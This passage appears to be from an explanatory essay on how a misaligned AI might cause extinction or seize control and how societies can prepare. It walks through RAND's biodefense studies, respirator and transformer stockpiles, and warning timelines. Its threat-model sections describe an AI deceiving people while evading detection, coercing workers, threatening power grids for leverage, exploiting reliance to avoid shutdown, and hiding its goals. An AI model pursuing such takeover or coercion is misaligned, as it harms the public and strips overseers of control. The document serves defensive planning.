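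Lee also doubts that AI would know enough to run a chip factory. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, everyone else might need decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is unwritten. Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do this work because it is profitable, and that a more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

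An AI that could use willing or coerced human workers would need less from its robots. Cotra suggests a few thousand people might be enough to support millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, possibly tens of millions, because people would still have to do small but essential jobs in mines, forests and cable tunnels around the world. If Lee is right, an AI would have a strong reason to avoid a pandemic for a long time. But Cotra warns that AI could take over while it still depended on people, so that dependence is no reason to delay safety measures.

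### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 RAND report, examines the same dependence. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The three researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate heating of the climate, but did not estimate how likely it was to try.

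The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all the warheads in the world, more than 12,000, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. They could not rule out extinction by disease, but they thought the AI would have to pursue communities that had isolated themselves. They concluded that extreme heating could kill everyone, although they were unsure how AI would help to cause it.

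In every scenario, the AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Two delays favor humanity. Killing the last survivors would take additional work after society had begun to collapse, and by then, according to a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the infrastructure on which AI currently depends "would almost certainly shut down". In the heating scenario, the AI would first have to run a huge industrial operation without anyone stopping it.

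Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that RAND's skeptical conclusion conflicts with the warnings of many top AI researchers, and that its recommendations discourage pausing AI development. Even if causing extinction would take decades, an AI that had already escaped human control could take the time to build its robots first. Extra decades don't help people who can no longer resist, so defenders most need to prevent the earlier loss of control.

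RAND also used a very strict standard, which excluded both a catastrophe that killed most of humanity and a permanent takeover that left people alive.

### Why an AI might destroy equipment

An AI's need for electricity and chips restrains it only if it aims to keep running. Amodei considers systems that become destructive without seeking power, and one of these might wreck a grid even if it could not survive the blackout. The lack of replacement transformers would not deter it, though people would have to live with the shortage for years.

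An AI that destroyed equipment as a step toward taking control would also face the shortage of replacements. It might need a power system or communications network to fail only briefly, and it would want to use the same system afterward, so it would have a reason to prefer damage it could reverse. The defenders' chances would then depend more on whether operators could restore service by hand within hours than on how long it took to buy a transformer.

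An AI could gain influence by threatening a power grid, without destroying anything. A threat against every grid in the world would not be very believable if carrying it out would also shut down the AI, but the AI could threaten a country where it had no important computers. Long lead times for transformers make the threat stronger, because officials know they could not repair the damage soon. A country with enough spare transformers would find it easier to refuse.

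The AI might not have to make a threat. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that if hospitals, banks or power companies depend on an AI, switching it off may cause serious disruption. Managers with the legal authority and physical access to stop it could still hesitate because they have no workable alternative. The paper recommends independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and tested procedures for changing over. If a hospital had to train new staff before it could turn off a misaligned AI, the AI would have that much longer to act.

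## Whether slow defenses can be ready beforehand

A country that has already bought a defense only has to deliver it, which can cut the wait from months to days. Makers of protective equipment need about three months or more to raise output in an emergency, as Greenawald, Moore and colleagues note in *Developing a methodology to collect empirical data that informs policy and practices* (2021). A truck can carry a stockpiled respirator from a warehouse to a hospital in a day or two. In the formula for the exposure window, buying early moves the defenders' starting date *d* earlier by years.

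The United States had too few respirators in storage when Covid-19 arrived in 2020. The federal stockpile held about 13 million N95s, disposable respirators that filter out about 95% of airborne particles. The government placed its first bulk order on March 12 and larger ones on March 21, but expected no big deliveries until the end of April, according to Fortune (2020).

Stockpiling works best for equipment that people can choose without knowing what the attack will be. A respirator filters out any airborne virus, but a vaccine has to match the virus and may sit in storage awaiting a trial, as Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine did.

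### RAND's three scenarios

In the RAND report *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (2025), Patel, Milton and colleagues examine whether equipment could keep the United States running through three extreme biological threats. They focus on about 16 million "vital workers", who maintain services such as electricity, food and water. The goal is to keep at least half of these workers healthy until a vaccine is ready, though the researchers call the 50% threshold arbitrary.

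| Scenario | What the disease does | Half of vital workers infected by | Main defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Spreads through the air, doubling every 3.43 days even under lockdown | Day 79 | Respirators and clean air |
| Silent | Spreads before anyone has symptoms, doubling every 1.6 days | Day 44 | The same, plus genetic sequencing to detect it |
| Saturating | Grows outdoors until it contaminates the air everywhere | No estimate | Sealed shelters and protective suits |

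In all three, the disease kills everyone it infects. Patel and colleagues are not sure that such diseases are possible, but equipment that worked against them should also work against milder ones.

They combine this near-worst disease with a near-best response. The government acts immediately after the first death, and everyone except vital workers stays at home. Vital workers always wear respirators indoors and never miss work out of fear. A vaccine is available to the whole population 130 days after the first death, much sooner than anyone has managed for a new disease. Even so, in the fast scenario it arrives about 51 days after half of the vital workers have caught the disease. Respirator factories that needed three months to raise their output would also be too late.

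The optimism about how many people will keep working matters a great deal. The Federation of American Scientists memo *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* cites a Department of Homeland Security plan that projects up to 40% of workers could be absent in an extreme pandemic. If fear and family duties alone kept 40% of vital workers at home, the disease would have to incapacitate only another 10% before half were missing.

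### Combining respirators with clean air

A respirator's protection factor is the number of times it reduces the particles that get through. With a factor of 200, the wearer breathes in one particle for every 200 in the room. Write *P*in for the protection of the person breathing in, *P*out for the reduction in what an infected wearer breathes out, and λ for the number of equivalent air changes per hour. One equivalent air change per hour removes or kills about 63% of the germs in a room's air within an hour, and 2.5 deal with about 92%. For the fast scenario, Patel and colleagues require

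*P*in × *P*out × λ ≥ (10 × 10,000) / 1 = 100,000

The 10,000 is the number of infectious particles a patient gives off each hour, and the 1 is the number needed to infect someone. The 10 measures exposure. For example, a hospital worker who breathes one cubic meter of air an hour and spends 1,000 hours in rooms with one infectious person per 100 cubic meters has an exposure of 1 × 1,000 × 1/100 = 10.

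Reusable respirators have a rubbery facepiece and replaceable filters. In laboratory tests, some models reached an average protection factor of 200. If they filter exhaled air as well as inhaled air, the two factors multiply to 40,000, and 2.5 air changes an hour in the room provide the remaining protection needed. But many models release exhaled air through an unfiltered valve. If these gave other people no protection, the room would need 500 air changes an hour, which isn't feasible.

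The result also depends heavily on fit. If both factors were 50 instead of 200, a room would need 40 air changes an hour. US regulators credit these respirators with a factor of only 10, a cautious figure meant to hold for about 95% of wearers. But the requirement assumes that a single particle can infect someone, which is the worst possible case. If it took 100 particles, factors of 50 would be enough with less than half an air change an hour.

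Patel and colleagues therefore recommend one reusable respirator with filtered exhalation for each of the 16 million vital workers, and 2.5 air changes an hour wherever they work. If each worker has 100 square meters of floor under a 3-meter ceiling, their workplaces hold 4.8 billion cubic meters of air. Cleaning that air 2.5 times an hour would take about 10 million portable air cleaners that each deliver 1,200 cubic meters of clean air an hour.

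That output comes from tests of a unit built from a household fan and filters for about $70. People could probably build many of these during an emergency if they had the filters, but few could make a good respirator. Open windows and ultraviolet lamps would also count toward the 2.5 air changes.

Buterin's plan would put similar equipment in nearly all shared buildings. RAND's plan needs it only in vital workplaces, because everyone else would stay at home. This makes the equipment much easier to install, but the country could not keep everyone else at home for long.

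### Why clean air has had little federal support

Stricter standards for indoor air could gradually equip many buildings without an emergency program. Faster progress would need research money, but most US biodefense funding goes to medicines. By law, Project BioShield, one of the main funds, can pay only for countermeasures against threats on an official list.

Jacob Swett and Aman Patel argue in rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* that this excludes air filters, ultraviolet light and better respirators from the federal program for advanced research and development. They want Congress to remove the restriction and the health department to review such technologies regularly. Both work for Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that develops such defenses, and Patel also led the RAND study, so the two sources are not independent.

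Government spending supports their complaint. According to HSToday's *GAO*, the health department committed nearly $5 billion to medical countermeasures outside its Covid-19 budget between 2015 and 2021, mostly for anthrax and smallpox. Those purchases might save many lives in an anthrax attack but could not protect anyone from a new coronavirus.

### Detecting a silent outbreak in time

Stockpiled respirators are useless if nobody knows there is an outbreak. For the silent scenario, Patel and colleagues propose sequencing nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers a day and wastewater from aircraft at ten major airports. Software would look for unfamiliar genetic sequences that keep appearing, so nobody would have to specify the disease in advance.

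They aim to detect the disease before it has infected 1% of the population. If infections doubled every 1.6 days, the disease would spread from 1% to half of the population in about nine days. The government would have those nine days to investigate the alarm, announce a lockdown and get respirators to 16 million people, though the lockdown would slow the spread.

The two systems together would cost about $260 million a year. The estimate is rough, partly because the report gives inconsistent amounts of sequencing. Its detailed calculation uses about 515 million genetic fragments a day from the swabs and 90 billion from the wastewater, while its summary gives 16 million and 145 billion.

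### How long would the stockpile last?

In 2022 the federal stockpile held about 540 million disposable N95s. FAS counts about 50 million essential workers in the United States. If each used one a day, the supply would last

540 million / 50 million ≈ 11 days

RAND's narrower count of 16 million workers stretches this to about 34 days, still far short of the 130 days until a vaccine.

Reusable respirators change the calculation because one can last a worker the whole pandemic. The table compares the two types for 50 million workers over 130 days, using FAS's prices.

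| | Disposable N95s | Reusable respirators |
|---|---|---|
| Number needed | 6.5 billion | 50 million |
| Price of each | About $1 | $20–40 |
| Total cost | About $6.5 billion | $1–2 billion |

An equivalent supply of reusable respirators also takes up about 1.5% of the warehouse space. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) recommended that Congress pay for American-made ones and warned that the mask shortages of 2020 would probably recur.

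The stockpile may have shrunk since 2022. It grew from 13 million N95s to 540 million in about two years, so most of them probably date from 2020 or later. A typical N95 has a five-year shelf life, which means many will have expired by the end of 2026 unless the government has replaced them. Federal departments also bought about 2.7 million reusable respirators in 2023 and 2024, roughly a sixth of the number RAND recommends, but it is unclear how many of them filter exhaled air.

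Responsibility for ordinary supplies is moving to the states. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which runs the federal stockpile, gives priority to specialized medicines and other products that are hard to buy commercially. ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) describes state and local stockpiles as the first source of products that anyone can buy, and acknowledges that these stockpiles have no dedicated federal funding. Many states had already begun discarding the protective equipment they bought in 2020, according to FAS.

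### Expired masks and slow deliveries

Stored equipment ages. Greenawald and colleagues collected inventories from 20 American stockpiles holding about 53 million respirators, 69% of which had been there for between 5 and 10 years. Four of the ten warehouses they visited neither controlled nor monitored temperature and humidity. Old respirators are not necessarily bad, but when US government researchers tested N95s from the federal stockpile, some products differed substantially from newly bought ones, according to AIHA's *NIOSH Tests Effects of Stockpiling Respirators on Fit, Strap Elasticity* (2021).

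The filters of reusable respirators last two to five years in storage and the facepieces five to ten, so a stockpile is a continuing expense. FAS estimates the cost at about $3 per worker per year, or $48 million a year for RAND's figure of 16 million workers. Employers could also have workers practice wearing the respirators by using them during wildfires and flu outbreaks, and replace them as they wear out.

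Delivery can use up much of the time that stockpiling saves. States normally have to request supplies from the federal stockpile, and each state then decides who gets them. Patel and colleagues recommend buying enough equipment to check the fit of respirators on all 16 million workers within a week. They would start with the people who make and distribute respirators and air cleaners, because everyone else depends on those workers for protection.

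FAS proposes keeping a respirator for every essential worker at the workplace, which would avoid most of the delivery. Each respirator takes up about as much space as a large coffee mug, and workers could try them on beforehand. FAS would also accept contracts that give an employer the right to buy from a manufacturer when a pandemic starts. These contracts are convenient, but employers would again have to wait for production, and the manufacturer's own workers may be ill.

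### Defenses that are hard to store

Respirators are easy to stock because a few sizes fit most people. Large transformers are much harder to stock because a spare has to match the site. For some products, a country can store the ingredients instead and decide later what to make from them. This saves the time it takes to get the ingredients, but a factory still has to make the product.

A stockpile can fall far short against a new kind of threat, as RAND's saturating scenario shows. Its example is mirror bacteria, which might grow outdoors and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Patel and colleagues calculate that people would need about 100-million-fold protection, averaged over a year, but a reusable respirator provides only 200-fold protection. The whole population would have to live in sealed shelters with filtered air, and workers who went outside would probably need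 gastight suits with their own air supply.

The researchers think it is probably impossible to store everything this would require. They recommend starting with research and prototypes, then building a small number of shelters for national leaders and the workers who support them, and preparing designs that factories could produce quickly for everyone else. That leaves most of the physical work until after the attack. Shelters can also be designed in advance only for dangers that people have already recognized, such as mirror bacteria.

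### How much warning would be enough?

Suppose that a government decides to prepare only when it has evidence that dangerous AI is coming. The table compares three programs under these assumptions:

- The government needs a year to agree on a program, find the money and sign the contracts.
- Respirators and air cleaners for vital workers take another year, the shortest period that RAND considers.
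- A reserve of large transformers takes 30 months, about the average American wait in 2025.
- Installing filters or ultraviolet lamps in most shared buildings takes seven years, which is an invented figure.

| Program | Total time | One year's warning | Three years' warning | Ten years' warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators and air cleaners | 24 months | 12 months late | Ready | Ready |
| Transformer reserve | 42 months | 30 months late | 6 months late | Ready |
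| Clean air in most shared buildings | 96 months | 84 months late | 60 months late | Ready |

If the government took one month to decide instead of twelve, the transformers would be ready within three years. With one year's warning, the respirator order would still finish a month late, but about 14.7 million of the 16 million would have arrived in time if deliveries were steady. A partly delivered respirator order is worth much more than a program that has only reached the contract stage.

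Waiting for a warning also raises the price of the respirators and air cleaners. RAND roughly estimates that they would cost $1.8 billion if the country must be ready within a year and $900 million if it has three to five years, because manufacturers in a hurry must first pay for extra capacity. A government that waited could save at most the $900 million, and only if the danger never came. That saving is small compared with the harm from getting the equipment a year late.

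### What would count as a warning?

Tests of what AI can do give the earliest evidence. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds made much better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had help from a leading AI model. The commission says the results changed within months as new models came out. Making a weapon takes much more than a plan, and the trials were about human misuse, but respirators would also work against a disease that a misaligned AI released.

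Evidence about an AI's goals is less dependable than evidence about its capabilities. Cheating in training or a failed escape attempt would justify preparing defenses, but a model that hid its goals well might never show such signs. Governments would be safer if they acted on evidence of AI's capabilities without waiting for proof of its goals.

Even good evidence has to come several models before AI becomes dangerous. If a company releases a stronger model every six months, a 24-month program must begin four generations before that point. The transformer reserve would have to begin seven generations before, when the models might look harmless.

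Some of that evidence already exists for biology, such as Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025. If the US government had treated those measurements as its warning, then under the table's assumptions it would have respirators by mid-2027, transformers by the end of 2028 and cleaner air in most shared buildings by mid-2033. Experience with weaker AI may therefore come early enough for a respirator program, but there is less reason to expect this for the slower programs.

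The record of acting on warnings is poor. Congress paid for pandemic supplies in 2006, and the 2009 flu pandemic used up much of that stock and caused local shortages of respirators. More than ten years later, the federal stockpile had only 13 million N95s. Ten years was enough time for every program in the table, and the need for respirators was much clearer than the danger from a future AI.

### What governments have bought since 2025

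The US government placed the first supplies in a national reserve of drug ingredients at the end of 2025, according to ASPR's *Strengthening America's Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026). The reserve now has initial supplies of ingredients for antibiotics, painkillers, asthma drugs and several other types of medicine. ASPR is also working with 14 companies on American production of more than 30 critical medicines. Production of one of them, epinephrine, has returned to the United States after almost four decades abroad.

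These purchases would help in many emergencies, including an attack by a misaligned AI on shipping or foreign factories. They would help less against a new virus, although antibiotics and steroids can treat some of its complications.

ASPR is also mapping American medical factories to learn which products a disaster would interrupt. In November, ASPR (2026) said it had written plans for continued production into some federal manufacturing contracts. Such plans can include a second site or another supplier, which shortens recovery without requiring a warehouse.

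For respirators and other ordinary supplies, the federal government has mostly offered advice. After a presidential order in March 2025, it started a program for state and local stockpiles that offers technical help, planning tools and exercises, according to ASPR's *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program*. The agency also makes some supplies available to the states, and a few places have built substantial reserves, including one in North Dakota that serves the whole state. But federal auditors found in February 2026 that two major preparedness programs did not adequately track whether states could respond to an emergency, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report Finds Public Health Emergency Readiness Programs Lack Formal Coordination* (2026).

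Britain has made the most progress on detection. In January 2025 its government announced a system to quickly sequence samples from hospital patients with severe respiratory infections. Patel and colleagues think that, if it meets its goals, it would be the best example of large-scale detection that does not require knowing which disease to look for. It would be less useful against a silent outbreak, because it tests people who are already seriously ill. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a research project, has begun testing methods that use wastewater and swabs from the general population.

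Most of the other proposals remain recommendations. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made AI a technology priority in July 2026 and called for investment in surveillance, faster development of medicines and better screening of DNA orders, but it has no budget to fund these. Philanthropists helped pay for RAND's study, so they might also be able to afford some of the equipment. ASPR's descriptions of its work in 2026 include no order for 16 million reusable respirators or 10 million air cleaners.
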